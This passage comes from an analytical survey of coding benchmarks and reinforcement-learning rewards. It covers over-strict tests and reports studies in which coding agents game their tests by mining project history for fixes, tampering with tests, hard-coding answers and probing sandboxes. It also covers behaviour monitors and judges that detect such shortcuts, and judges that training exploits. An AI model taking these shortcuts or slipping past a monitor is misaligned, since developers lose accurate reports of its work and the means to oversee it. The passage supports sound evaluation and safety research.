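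Models can still pass some broken tasks. OpenAI reports that the best frontier model had passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, that model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Loose tests may have accepted incomplete work, or the model may have produced the unstated details that strict tests required.

### Testing the verdicts

Two later studies went beyond reviewers' opinions by changing the tasks and seeing whether the results changed.

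Aggarwal and Hu asked two models from different companies whether every reasonable, correct fix would pass a task's tests, and flagged the task if both answered no. They flagged 23 per cent of SWE-bench Verified and 35 per cent of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks. On a test set of tasks already known to be over-strict or sound, the two models had caught 89 per cent of the over-strict tasks and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the sound ones. However, that set contained only clear cases, and none of its sound tasks came from SWE-bench Pro.

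Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged requirements in SWE-bench Verified and retested 2,186 patches that had previously failed. Of these, 61 per cent passed. Weakening any test would produce some of this increase, so they also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. On those tests, 29 per cent of the failed patches passed, most of them on five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Loosening a strict test can therefore make it too loose, and they describe the score increases as upper bounds.

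Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, kept the tests and rewrote the instructions. They found 141 tasks whose tests required something the instruction didn't state. They repaired 119, mostly by adding the missing fact, and discarded 22. A second engineer then had to pass the hidden tests working from the new instruction alone.

One of the repaired tasks comes from a security scanner that lists the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, agents followed the instruction and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". None of the four agent set-ups that tried the original version solved it. After the engineers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems tested on the task succeeded. This is strong evidence that the missing detail caused the failures, rather than the difficulty of the programming.

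Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. That figure is much higher than OpenAI's estimate, partly because 247 of the 480 had faults in the grading software or the test environment.

### Unit-test scores as an imperfect standard

Accuracy figures for evaluators of whole repositories also depend on tests. In *NL2Repo-Bench*, Ding and colleagues report that generated repositories commonly fail because they don't match details the test suite expects, such as function signatures or class attributes. They suggest that agents miss subtle constraints, but don't report how often the specification states them.

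As precautions, Ding and colleagues documented the functions that the tests use and relaxed installation requirements unrelated to how the software works, such as a mandatory README file. But naming a function doesn't specify every error message, default value and unusual case. SWE-bench Pro's instructions also list requirements and interfaces, yet Aggarwal and Hu still flagged about a third of its tasks. The rate for NL2Repo-Bench could be quite different, since its specifications are much more detailed.

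An evaluator that disagrees with the tests can therefore be right. Suppose the duration library has 40 hidden tests, 8 of which check the exact wording of error messages. Library A does everything in the specification but words its messages differently, so it passes 32 tests (80 per cent). Library B uses the expected wording but can't handle weeks, and it passes 36 (90 per cent). An evaluator that prefers A has followed the specification, yet the comparison records a wrong pick and a regret of 0.10.

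The effect on the correlations depends on whether the tests and the evaluator make the same mistakes. Let q be a repository's true quality, x its unit-test score and y its evaluation score. If the errors in x and y are independent of each other and of q, then

r(x, y) = r(x, q) · r(q, y).

Even a perfect evaluator, with r(q, y) = 1, could then have a correlation with the tests no higher than r(x, q), the correlation between the tests and true quality. Claude Opus 4.7's correlation with the unit tests was 0.708. If the tests' correlation with quality were 0.9, Opus 4.7's correlation with quality would be 0.708/0.9, or about 0.79. If the tests' correlation were 0.8, it would be about 0.89. The 0.9 and 0.8 are illustrative, because neither Ding and colleagues nor the Qwen team measured the tests' correlation with quality.

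Shared mistakes, by contrast, make the evaluator look more accurate than it is, because the tests and the evaluator agree when both miss a broken feature. Memorization could also inflate its measured accuracy. An evaluator that has memorized the original public library might score similar repositories higher, and so agree with the tests even where the tests demand more than the specification.

The published figures could therefore be too low or too high, as could best-of-N accuracy, regret and Kendall's τ. Large differences between evaluator models are still informative because all the models faced the same tests. Smaller differences could reflect how well each model predicts requirements that are in the tests but not in the specification. To check this, people could read the failed tests behind the largest disagreements, record whether the specification supports each one, and recalculate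 the figures using only the supported tests.

Better test design can prevent some of these disagreements. *ProgramBench* (2026) checks only what a program does when run, such as its output, exit codes and changes to files. Its tests never call a function directly, so they can't require a particular function name. They can require exact output, but that is part of the task, which is to reproduce an existing program's behaviour. If a specification left the wording open, the tests would need to accept different wordings.

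### Rewarding good guesses

An over-strict test used in training can discourage valid fixes. Aggarwal and Hu describe a Django issue about a date field that crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the function to return exactly "0-0-0", which isn't mentioned in the issue. A fix that returned the submitted values, as the field already does with other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

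Suppose a generator makes eight attempts at this task. All eight stop the crash, but only one happens to return "0-0-0", so only that one gets the reward. Reinforcement learning makes its choices more likely and those of the seven other correct attempts less likely. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning would keep the rewarded attempt and discard the rest. The generator learns nothing about preventing crashes in either case, since all eight attempts did that equally well.

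Some real training tasks have tests that demand more than the specification. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes an issue about an option missing from a program's help text. A judge agent restored the option and confirmed that it appeared, but the reward was zero because the test also required the function to return the text instead of printing it.

A generator can supply an unstated detail by guessing, by inferring it from the surrounding code or by recalling the original project. Inference is often good practice, because a programmer who joins a project should follow its conventions. But a generator that starts from an empty folder has no surrounding code, so it can fill gaps in the specification only from general programming habits and whatever it recalls of the original library.

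There is evidence that recall helps models pass such tests. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it considered almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced the parameter around version 4.1. The model may well have written good code, so this isn't necessarily a shortcut, but its score partly measured what it remembered.

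None of this shows how much training on over-strict tests increases guessing. The Qwen team compared filtered and unfiltered training, but the paper reports only benchmark scores. A direct test would count how often each model produced details that the tests required but the instructions left out.

Replacing the tests with an evaluator agent removes some of this pressure, because the agent can read an unfamiliar error message and accept it. But the agent can also invent requirements, like the overly prescriptive criteria in Raghavendra and colleagues' rubrics, and the generator would then learn to guess them. In Aggarwal and Hu's study, judges had to mark each of a test's requirements as stated, settled by convention or open, and quote the specification for each one they marked as stated. An evaluator could do the same with its own checklist and drop the open items before looking at the repository.

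## Shortcuts that pass tests, and how they are detected

A generator can pass tests without writing a solution itself, for instance by downloading the published fix or changing the tests. This differs from guessing an unstated detail or remembering it from the original project, where the generator still writes the code. Most of the evidence on these shortcuts comes from repair tasks, where someone has already fixed the bug and usually published the fix.

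### Seven behaviours

*The Verification Horizon* reports an automated review of Qwen-Turbo's trajectories on its training tasks. The review looked for seven behaviours that could let an agent pass the tests without debugging the code as intended. Overall, 59.99 per cent of the runs passed.

| Behaviour | What the agent does | Share of runs (%) | Runs that passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History mining | Searches the project's saved history for the fix | 21.11 | 56.55 |
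| Test tampering | Changes the tests or the results they expect | 3.69 | 47.29 |
| Set-up tampering | Changes how the tests run, or which ones run | 8.25 | 41.47 |
| Visible-test overfitting | Writes code for the particular cases in the tests it can see | 30.00 | 51.62 |
| Evaluator-aware patching | Decides what to change by reasoning about the grading | 8.78 | 56.39 |
| Solution retrieval | Obtains the fix itself, such as the developers' patch | 4.32 | 72.34 |
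| External fix lookup | Searches outside sources for information about the fix | 7.03 | 61.69 |

One run can show several behaviours, so the shares can't be added up to get a total rate of cheating. Not every instance is a shortcut either, so the paper's term for the behaviours, "hacking-susceptible", is fair. Its example of test tampering is an agent that added a new file to Django's test folder to reproduce a bug. Its example of set-up tampering is an agent that planned to skip some of a web browser's tests on versions of a library where the feature doesn't work. Skipping tests for that reason can be legitimate. Programmers also read tests for clues about what code should do, and it is hard to say where that becomes overfitting.

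The first five behaviours exploit what the paper calls static-environment leakage, meaning opportunities that exist before the run starts. For example, the project's history may contain later changes, or the agent may be able to edit the tests. Developers can close many of these leaks in advance. The Qwen team had already removed later changes from the histories and disabled the network for tasks that didn't need it.

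The last two involve active searching, which depends on what the agent looks for. Developers can't list every web page that might contain a fix, and an agent may find new routes as it improves. The division isn't perfect, since searching a project's history is also active, and an open network connection is part of the environment. But it separates leaks that developers can find by inspecting the environment from behaviour they can find only by watching the agent.

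Runs with any of the first five behaviours passed less often than average. Runs that retrieved a solution passed 12.35 percentage points more often, and runs that looked up a fix passed 1.70 points more often. The team concludes that closing the known leaks had reduced the advantage of exploiting them, but that active searching could still help runs pass.

The pass rates alone don't show whether shortcuts help agents pass, because agents may turn to shortcuts when they are stuck. Suppose an agent solves 20 per cent of a group of hard tasks without tampering with the set-up and 40 per cent when it tampers. Tampering doubles its chances, but the tampered runs pass less often than the overall 59.99 per cent. Comparing runs of the same task with and without each behaviour would give a better estimate of its effect.

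Solution retrieval contributed little to the overall pass rate because it occurred in only about 5 per cent of the passing runs (0.0432 × 0.7234 / 0.5999). But training can make a shortcut more common, even if it starts in only a few per cent of runs.

### The behaviour monitor

To stop this, the Qwen team added a behaviour monitor to reinforcement learning. For each run, it logs the commands, network connections, version-control operations, opened and edited files, and final patch. It then compares this record with a set of high-risk patterns. Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for, what the agent might have learned from the leak, and how to respond. If a run matches a pattern, a penalty reduces its reward, even if its patch passes every test.

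The team updates the monitor's patterns during training. At regular intervals, an AI reviewer examines a sample of recent runs, prioritizing those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. When it finds a new shortcut in several runs, the team adds it to the patterns for the next round. Reviewing passing runs matters because a shortcut that the monitor misses would otherwise look like ordinary success.

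*The Verification Horizon* compares Qwen-Turbo's results on three benchmarks after training with and without the monitor. Clean success is the share of runs that passed without triggering the monitor, and hacked success is the share that passed but triggered it. Together they make up the ordinary pass rate. In each cell, the first figure is for training without the monitor and the second is for training with it.

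| Benchmark | Clean success (%) | Hacked success (%) | All passing runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49 → 64.98 | 41.35 → 0.70 | 77.84 → 65.68 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73 → 66.33 | 23.76 → 0.84 | 74.49 → 67.17 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43 → 50.27 | 20.61 → 0.13 | 54.04 → 50.40 |
| Average | 40.22 → 60.53 | 28.57 → 0.56 | 68.79 → 61.09 |

Training with the monitor raised average clean success by 20.31 points but lowered the ordinary pass rate by 7.70. A developer who looked only at pass rates would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. The training curves also show that, without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high late in training while clean success fell sharply.

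The rise in clean success doesn't necessarily mean that the model became better at fixing bugs. If h is the share of runs that trigger the monitor and c is the pass rate among the rest, then

clean success = (1 − h) × c.

Without the monitor, h averaged 37.76 per cent, which makes c about 65 per cent. With the monitor, h was 1.31 per cent and c about 61 per cent. The whole increase came from the fall in h. The small fall in c doesn't show that the model got worse, because it may have used the shortcuts it wasn't trained against on harder tasks, leaving easier ones among the clean runs.

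Clean success also counts every hacked success as a failure, although the model might have solved some of those tasks without the shortcut. The unmonitored model would have matched the monitored model's 60.53 per cent if it had solved about 71 per cent of them that way (20.31/28.57). That is possible, so we can't tell from these figures how much the monitor improved the model's ability. If the monitor's verdicts are right, the figures do show a large change in how the model passed the tests.

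Those verdicts are the weak point, because the same monitor penalised the model in training and measured the result. If Qwen-Turbo had learned a shortcut outside the pattern set, the monitor would have missed it and the run would still have counted as a success. Frequent updates make this less likely but can't rule it out. The result needs to be checked with a detector that wasn't used in training.

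### Checking trajectories with other models

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a check in *Shortcutting the Fix*, though they didn't apply it to Qwen-Turbo. They had three model judges read complete trajectories and decided each case by majority vote. For each type of shortcut, a judge recorded whether the agent had attempted it and whether the agent had obtained helpful hidden information. A separate column records whether the patch then passed the tests. Recording these results separately prevents a failed search from being counted as a successful shortcut.

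Three open models were tested on SWE-bench Multilingual, three times per task. One set of runs used ordinary instructions. Another added an originality instruction, which told the agent to work from the given repository and not to use published fixes, later versions or remembered solutions. The table shows the results with network access.

| Model | Instructions | Attempted a shortcut (%) | Passed with a successful shortcut (%) | All passing runs (%) |
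|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Ordinary | 60.7 | 35.7 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Originality | 14.2 | 2.9 | 73.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Ordinary | 84.7 | 63.9 | 87.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Originality | 9.8 | 2.9 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Ordinary | 90.1 | 72.1 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Originality | 13.8 | 5.7 | 76.9 |

Subtracting the shortcut passes from all passes gives a rough equivalent of clean success. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, this figure rose from 17.5 to 71.2 per cent when the instructions changed. The model was not retrained between the two conditions, so the rise doesn't reflect greater skill. It had been taking shortcuts on many tasks that it could solve without them. The same may be true of Qwen-Turbo without the monitor, which is another reason not to interpret its gain in clean success as a gain in skill.

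Under ordinary instructions, disabling the network cut shortcut passes to between 15.2 and 26.3 per cent, though attempts stayed between 58.7 and 91.0 per cent. The environment's history no longer contained the fix either, so recall from training probably accounts for some of the remaining passes. Ludwig and colleagues count code written from a remembered fix as a shortcut, but the Qwen team's seven behaviours in *The Verification Horizon* don't include recall, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable.

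The gap between attempted and successful shortcuts was even larger on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 original tasks. With ordinary instructions and network access, the models attempted shortcuts in 55.5 to 89.1 per cent of runs, but only 3.2 to 7.7 per cent of runs passed with the help of a successful shortcut. A model can therefore attempt shortcuts often and still earn most of its score without them.

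The judges agreed with human annotators on 87.8 per cent of decisions about attempts and 82.3 per cent of decisions about successes in runs by Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Agreement was highest under ordinary instructions with the network on, where nearly every run contained an attempt. It was lower under the originality instruction, where missed shortcuts would make the instruction look more effective than it is. The three judges were the same models whose runs they audited, so they could share blind spots with the agents. They are still a more independent check than the Qwen monitor, because no agent had trained against their verdicts. Running a similar panel on both versions of Qwen-Turbo, with people checking a sample of the runs in which it finds no shortcuts, would show how much of the reported drop in hacking is real.

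Unusual scores can also reveal a shortcut before anyone reads a trajectory. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run in which the SWE-bench Pro score of the company's Laguna M.1 model rose 20 per cent over a weekend, to about 64 per cent. Scores on other benchmarks didn't jump in the same way, so the developers suspected reward hacking and soon found the exploit. Comparing scores across benchmarks takes almost no effort, but it would miss a shortcut that works on every benchmark or spreads slowly.

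### Looking for answers that aren't there

Removing the answer from the environment doesn't stop agents from looking for it. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested eight models three times on each of 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the FFmpeg media software and the LLVM compiler project. Gui chose tasks that models solved only some of the time, blocked the network and removed all later changes from the projects' histories. The agents could read files and propose a fix but couldn't edit anything.

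Gui sorts the attempts into three levels of severity. The mildest is searching the project's history for later changes. The next is searching the version-control system's internal storage for changes that no longer appear in the history. The most severe is leaving the project to search the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests, or probing the limits of the sandbox.

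Nearly every model made such attempts, and they occurred on 18 of the 20 tasks. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was working on a timing bug in the Linux kernel. It reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the developers' fix might still be somewhere on the machine. It searched in several places, found nothing, and went back to planning its own fix. On an FFmpeg task, GLM-5.3-Flash remembered that a published fix existed and tried to download the current code. When that failed, it worked out a fix from the code it had.

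None of these attempts could succeed, so the study can't show how many would have raised a score. Gui's main results also combine the three runs of each task, so they show which behaviours occurred but not how often. Some of the counted behaviour may be ordinary engineering. In one task, FFmpeg fails to build, and Gui accepts that inspecting the installed packages is a reasonable part of fixing it. An agent repairing a kernel driver might likewise have a good reason to look at installed system files.

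The differences between models are large enough that some misclassification would not erase them. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, MiniMax M3.1 Flash showed at least one counted behaviour on nine, while Kimi K2.7 showed one only on the build failure. Gui also links attempts to task difficulty. The two tasks with no attempts were correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label, which look easy. But 20 tasks chosen from the edge of the models' ability are too few, and too similar in difficulty, to establish how strong the link is.

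Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran as a baseline, showed a counted behaviour only on the build failure. Gui takes this as evidence that Anthropic has fixed the reward hacking reported in earlier Claude models, but an audit by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, suggests otherwise. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63 per cent of Opus 4.8 Max's successful runs on SWE-bench Pro retrieved the fix instead of deriving it. The model's score dropped sharply when Cursor sealed the projects' histories and restricted internet access.

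Both results can be right because the conditions differed. Gui's agents had no network access and only had to propose a plan, while Cursor's audit covered complete attempts at a public benchmark. A model that doesn't look for answers in one environment may do so in another, so developers need to check for shortcuts in the environment they use.

Gui argues that the models learned to search as a shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, since Qwen-Turbo came to rely more on shortcuts during training without a monitor. But Gui didn't examine how any of the models were trained. Programmers who maintain old versions of software often check whether someone has already fixed a bug, and models could have picked up the habit from them. To test Gui's explanation, a developer could train two copies of one model, one in environments that leak answers and one in sealed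 environments, and compare how often each copy searches when there is nothing to find.

### Visible and hidden tests for whole programs

A generator that starts from an empty folder has no project history to search, and it can't edit tests that it can't reach. It can still download an existing library, which is why the Qwen team disabled the network in its repository-generation runs. If developers give it some of the tests, it can also write code that works for those tests and little else.

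*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how well success on visible tests carries over to realistic use. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, with a reference version of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent gets a specification, starter code with empty functions, and visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. Hidden tests use several features together. For a database, the visible tests might check table joins and record grouping separately, while a hidden test uses both in one query.

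The main measure is the gap

Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

Suppose the duration library passes all its visible tests for reading text and for adding durations. But the reading function returns seconds and the adding function expects minutes, so every hidden test that reads two durations from text and adds them fails. If those are 40 per cent of the hidden tests and the rest pass, the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates is 40 points.

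Zhao and colleagues ran about 2,000 experiments with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode. Pass rates on visible tests were close to the maximum in most settings, but pass rates on hidden tests varied widely. The largest gap between the two rates was 21 points on tasks with reference versions under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those above 25,000 lines.

The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points (the abstract gives 28) for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference version, or about 50 points from the smallest task to the largest. These figures describe the bad cases, but the average gap also grew with size.

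Size is a weak predictor for any particular project, accounting for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). It is also confounded with other differences between the tasks. Seven of the nine small tasks are in Python, while all of the large ones are in C or Go. Some large tasks also have few tests, such as a database with 11 hidden ones, where a single failure lowers the score by about 9 points. The trend is a good reason to distrust visible tests on large projects, but it doesn't reliably predict how much a given score is inflated.

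Stronger models, as measured by the broad multiple-choice exam MMLU, had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, but no model closed the gap completely. Visible scores were almost the same for stronger and weaker models, so the difference came from the hidden tests.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the search strategy, the outer loop that has an agent revise its program repeatedly. Linear keeps revising the latest version. Autoresearch does the same but keeps the version with the best visible score. AIDE tries several revisions and builds on whichever scores best. None was consistently better. Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points with all three. Codex got its best hidden score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, whereas OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. Zhao and colleagues conclude that strategy matters less than the model's ability. More steps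 didn't reliably help either, and the worst gaps often grew.

One run shows how a search can select a shortcut without any training. Codex was building a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. An early version was a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. A later version stored the correct outputs for the visible tests and compiled nothing. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE kept it because its visible score was higher.

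### Does the gap measure gaming?

The two compilers fit Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, because the one that memorised answers scores higher on the visible tests and the real one scores higher on the hidden tests. A positive gap shows only that a single program did better on the visible tests than on the hidden ones, so it doesn't establish this kind of reversal in ranking.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between visible and hidden test scores the reward hacking gap. They argue that a positive gap shows that the agent gamed the visible tests, since the hidden tests add no requirements to the specification and a correct program would pass both sets. This doesn't follow, because an unfinished program can also pass easy tests and fail harder ones. Their own inspection found that deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, an agent had built features that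 worked separately but not together. One database, which Zhao and colleagues say was not a case of deliberate hacking, passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that its joining code had created.

Ordinary mistakes can even produce a gap that grows with the size of the project. Suppose a generator makes an honest attempt at every feature, and each feature passes its simple visible test but works in only 95 per cent of realistic uses. If failures are independent, the chance that a hidden test using k features will pass is

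0.95^k.

The pass rate is 95 per cent for tests that use one feature, 77 per cent for five and 60 per cent for ten. The gap therefore grows from 5 to 40 points as the tests combine more features, even if the agent never tries to exploit the visible tests. Larger programs tend to have more features to combine, so the trend with size could have the same cause.

One compiler tested on SpecBench had not been optimised against it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler under human supervision, with another large suite of C programs as the target, and it passes that entire suite. On SpecBench it passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from hidden tests that require a compiler to reject invalid programs. Zhao and colleagues treat this as reward hacking too, because the compiler's developers had aimed at a suite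 that contains only valid programs. But the gap can't be the result of gaming SpecBench's visible tests, which played no part in the compiler's development. It is better described as a missing feature that neither the target suite nor SpecBench's visible tests had exposed.

Autonomous agents using AIDE had a median gap of 55 points on the same task. Overfitting may account for some of the extra 40 points, but the agents also had less human help and smaller budgets, so the comparison can't show how much.

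Adding harder tests to the visible set had mixed results. For one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 when the agent could see tests that combined features. For the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and for several other tasks it barely changed. The database result suggests that the agent could do the work but had lacked the feedback. Where the gap barely changed, the agent probably couldn't make the features work together even when the visible tests required it.

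A more direct experiment would have the same generator build each program with and without the visible tests, then compare hidden scores. If access to the tests lowered the hidden score, that would be good evidence that optimising for them did harm. If the hidden score stayed the same or rose, most of the gap between visible and hidden scores would reflect unfinished work. Developers would want to know about the gap in either case, because it means the visible tests overstate the program's quality. But they would need to change what the generator is rewarded for if the cause were gaming, and use a more capable generator if it were unfinished work.

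The gap can also be zero when something is badly wrong. A program that fails every test has no gap, so the hidden pass rate has to be reported with it. A copied library that passes both sets of tests also has no gap, so this measure cannot detect the shortcut that benefited Qwen-Turbo most. A behaviour monitor could catch the copying, but it would not flag a generator that took no shortcuts and built features that don't work together.

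### When reading the code is enough

Hidden tests are less useful when they resemble the visible ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave agents 154 difficult programming contest problems, along with a test script and most of the test cases, all in files the agents could edit. It kept 30 per cent of each problem's test cases hidden, up to ten per problem. To detect reward hacking, it used the hidden tests, a check for edits to the test files, and model judges that read the problem and the final code. People reviewed the flagged cases.

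Clear reward hacking was rare on the 145 problems with sound tests. Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers to test cases in 0.7 per cent of its solutions, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so in 2.1 per cent. Google's Gemini CLI never hard-coded answers on these problems, but it changed the testing script once. The other nine problems had tests that rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Codex hard-coded answers on four of these, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. The samples are small, but they suggest that over-strict tests can encourage shortcuts as well as guessing.

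Claude Code also wrote what Gabor and colleagues call "heuristic solutions" for 20.7 per cent of the sound problems. These take a structured approach that works for many cases but not all, such as solving small inputs properly and returning zero for every large one. The researchers consider them undesirable but not reward hacking, since they could be an agent's best effort at a problem it can't solve.

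Across all the problems, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of them were reward hacking, three were heuristic, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three more heuristic solutions by Claude Code passed every test, including the hidden ones. Some hard-coded solutions failed even the visible tests, so they would be missed if only passing programs were examined.

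The model judges did better. On the sound problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution and missed no known cases, and GPT-4.1 made no errors. Adding hidden tests improved detection very little. But Gabor and colleagues count only 12 cases among the 308 solutions by Codex and Claude Code, and their published rates imply that about four of these were on sound problems. A judge that catches 60 per cent of such cases would still have about a 13 per cent chance of catching all four. People also checked only some of the unflagged solutions, so a shortcut that every method missed could have gone unnoticed.

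SpecBench's hidden tests exposed far more failures than EvilGenie's, mainly because they combine features that the visible tests mostly check one at a time. EvilGenie's hidden tests are a random sample from the same pool as the visible ones, so a flawed method that handles most of the pool often passes both sets. The two studies also count different things. EvilGenie looks for code that evades the problem, while SpecBench counts any shortfall on the hidden tests, whatever the cause.

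The size of the code also affects how easily a shortcut can be found. A contest solution is usually short enough to read in full, so a list of hard-coded answers stands out. In a database program with 30,000 lines of code, the fault may be that two parts handle the same information differently, with no suspicious line in either. Gabor and colleagues warn that judges may do worse on larger codebases, and they cite another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, where judges were much less accurate on SWE-bench tasks than on contest problems.

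SpecBench didn't test model judges, so there is no direct comparison on whole programs. An evaluator agent that only reads the code might well spot a compiler made of memorised answers. It would probably have to write and run tests that combine features to find the ones that fail in combination.

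## What happens when a model trains against a judge

Judges can catch some shortcuts that tests miss, but a generator trained on a judge's score can learn to exploit the judge as well. A judge can wrongly credit code it never ran even when no generator is training against it. Training makes the problem worse because any feature of the code that reliably earns undeserved credit becomes more common.

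Suppose a generator can write a compact or a padded version of the duration library. The compact version has a true quality of 6.5. The padded version spreads the same features over more code, which makes it harder to maintain, so its true quality is 6. The judge measures quality perfectly, except that it adds one point for the extra length, so it gives the compact version 6.5 and the padded version 7.

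Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method of reinforcement learning, has the generator make several attempts at each task and compares their rewards. Each attempt's advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where Rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts are padded, the mean is 6.625, and the advantages are +1.73 for the padded attempts and −0.58 for the compact ones. Training makes padding more likely, so later groups contain more of it. By the time all eight attempts are padded, the average score has risen from 6.625 to 7, while the average quality has fallen from 6.375 to 6. The rewards are now equal, so this task has nothing more to teach, and an occasional compact attempt would only score lower.

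Dividing by σ means that a small bias can influence training as strongly as a large one when a generator's attempts are otherwise similar. If the bonus for length were 0.6 points, the padded version would lead by 0.1 instead of 0.5, but the advantages would be the same.

Some judge errors do little harm. A bonus added equally to every attempt drops out of the advantage, and random errors largely cancel out over many groups. If the judge gives longer code a fixed one-point bonus, a compact version that is better by more than a point still scores higher. A bonus that keeps growing with length is more dangerous, because the generator can always raise its score by adding code.

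Rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a cutoff of 7 would also keep the padded libraries and discard the compact ones. But the generator writes all its candidates before that training starts, so it can't adapt to the judge unless developers repeat the cycle of generating, judging and training, which reinforcement learning repeats at every step.

### Reading a web page or using it

The closest experiment to training on a repository evaluator is in *The Verification Horizon*, where the Qwen team used reinforcement learning with three judges to train models to write web pages. The two static judges, visual and hybrid, worked from source code and fixed screenshots, while the interactive judge operated the page in a browser.

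Models trained on the static judges wrote longer and longer CSS and JavaScript, which inflated their scores. The model trained on the interactive judge got higher test scores, and its output stayed about the same length. The paper plots these results but doesn't give a number for the gain. It also doesn't state which judge scored the test pages. If the interactive judge did, the model trained on it had an advantage.

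The static judge's instructions may explain why longer code scored well. Its checklists averaged 25.9 items per page, and 37.7 per cent of the items concerned functionality, such as whether a form rejects an invalid email address. According to the instructions, the judge can verify such behaviour only from the code. A page could therefore earn credit for a long, sensible-looking function that no button calls.

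The interactive judge works in three stages:

1. A planning model receives the criteria and a description of the page, including its controls and the keys it responds to. It writes the full list of actions in one go, such as filling in a form and pressing "submit".
2. A server carries out the actions in a real browser and records screenshots, changes to the page and error messages.
3. A judge model compares frames from the recording, along with the source code, with the criteria and gives a score.

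The Qwen team chose a fixed list of actions because an agent that decides each step after seeing the last one costs more, and its mistakes accumulate. But the planner can't respond to surprises. If a pop-up covers a form, the remaining clicks may miss the form, and it fails even though it works.

The choice of actions also affects the score. In one test, the team gave the planner the evaluation checklist and had it plan new actions for pages that a model had already written. Claude Opus 4.7's average Elo rating rose from 1517 to 1532, and an unfinished version of Qwen3.7-Max rose from 1483 to 1499. The ratings are calculated from comparisons between models, with the median model at 1500. The increases are only slightly larger than the usual variation between runs, but they are what one would expect if the original planner had not tried some working features.

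The team says the interactive judge resists padding because its reward comes from the page's behaviour and not from its source code. This is only partly right, because the judge model still receives the source code in the third stage. The recording gives the judge evidence against code that does nothing, but padding could still influence it.

People preferred pages from a model that had learned from this judge. The team had the judge choose among four attempts at each task and fine-tuned an intermediate version of Qwen-Plus on the chosen pages. Its score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. Its rating on QwenWebBench, an internal benchmark, rose from 1509 to 1545, but the human result is better evidence because the interactive judge also scores that benchmark. The human result shows that the judge selects good pages, but not that it would withstand a long run of reinforcement learning,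 since the model had little chance to adapt to the judge here.

The Qwen team says people immediately notice natural-looking animation, a comfortable visual hierarchy and general polish, but current evaluators struggle to judge them. Training a generator on the interactive judge therefore provides little reward for improving these qualities.

Other rewards for web pages combine running the page with looking at it. In *ReLook* (2025), a model judge scores screenshots taken at three moments, and the page gets zero if any screenshot is missing. This denies credit to code that looks plausible but doesn't display, but a page that displays well and does nothing can still score. *WebUIProof* (2026) adds to the reward the success rate of an agent that clicks through the page. It also gives a small bonus for richer code, to discourage pages that are too minimal. Because this bonus rewards complexity,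 it could encourage the same padding that the static judges rewarded unintentionally.

*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes interfaces that score highly with a judge although their controls can't submit what the user entered. To address this, it has a simulated user operate the interface and a second agent act on whatever the interface submits. An auditing system compares the outcome with the judge's reward, looks for recurring mismatches and revises the reward before training. It tests each revision on saved interfaces, so any change in score must come from the new reward, not the generator. Developers could likewise test a revised repository evaluator on a fixed set of repositories.

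### Weak judges and incomplete rubrics

A model may pad its code because the judge credits code that doesn't meet a criterion, or because the checklist rewards additions without penalising bloat. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes, though it studies written answers to medical and science questions instead of code.

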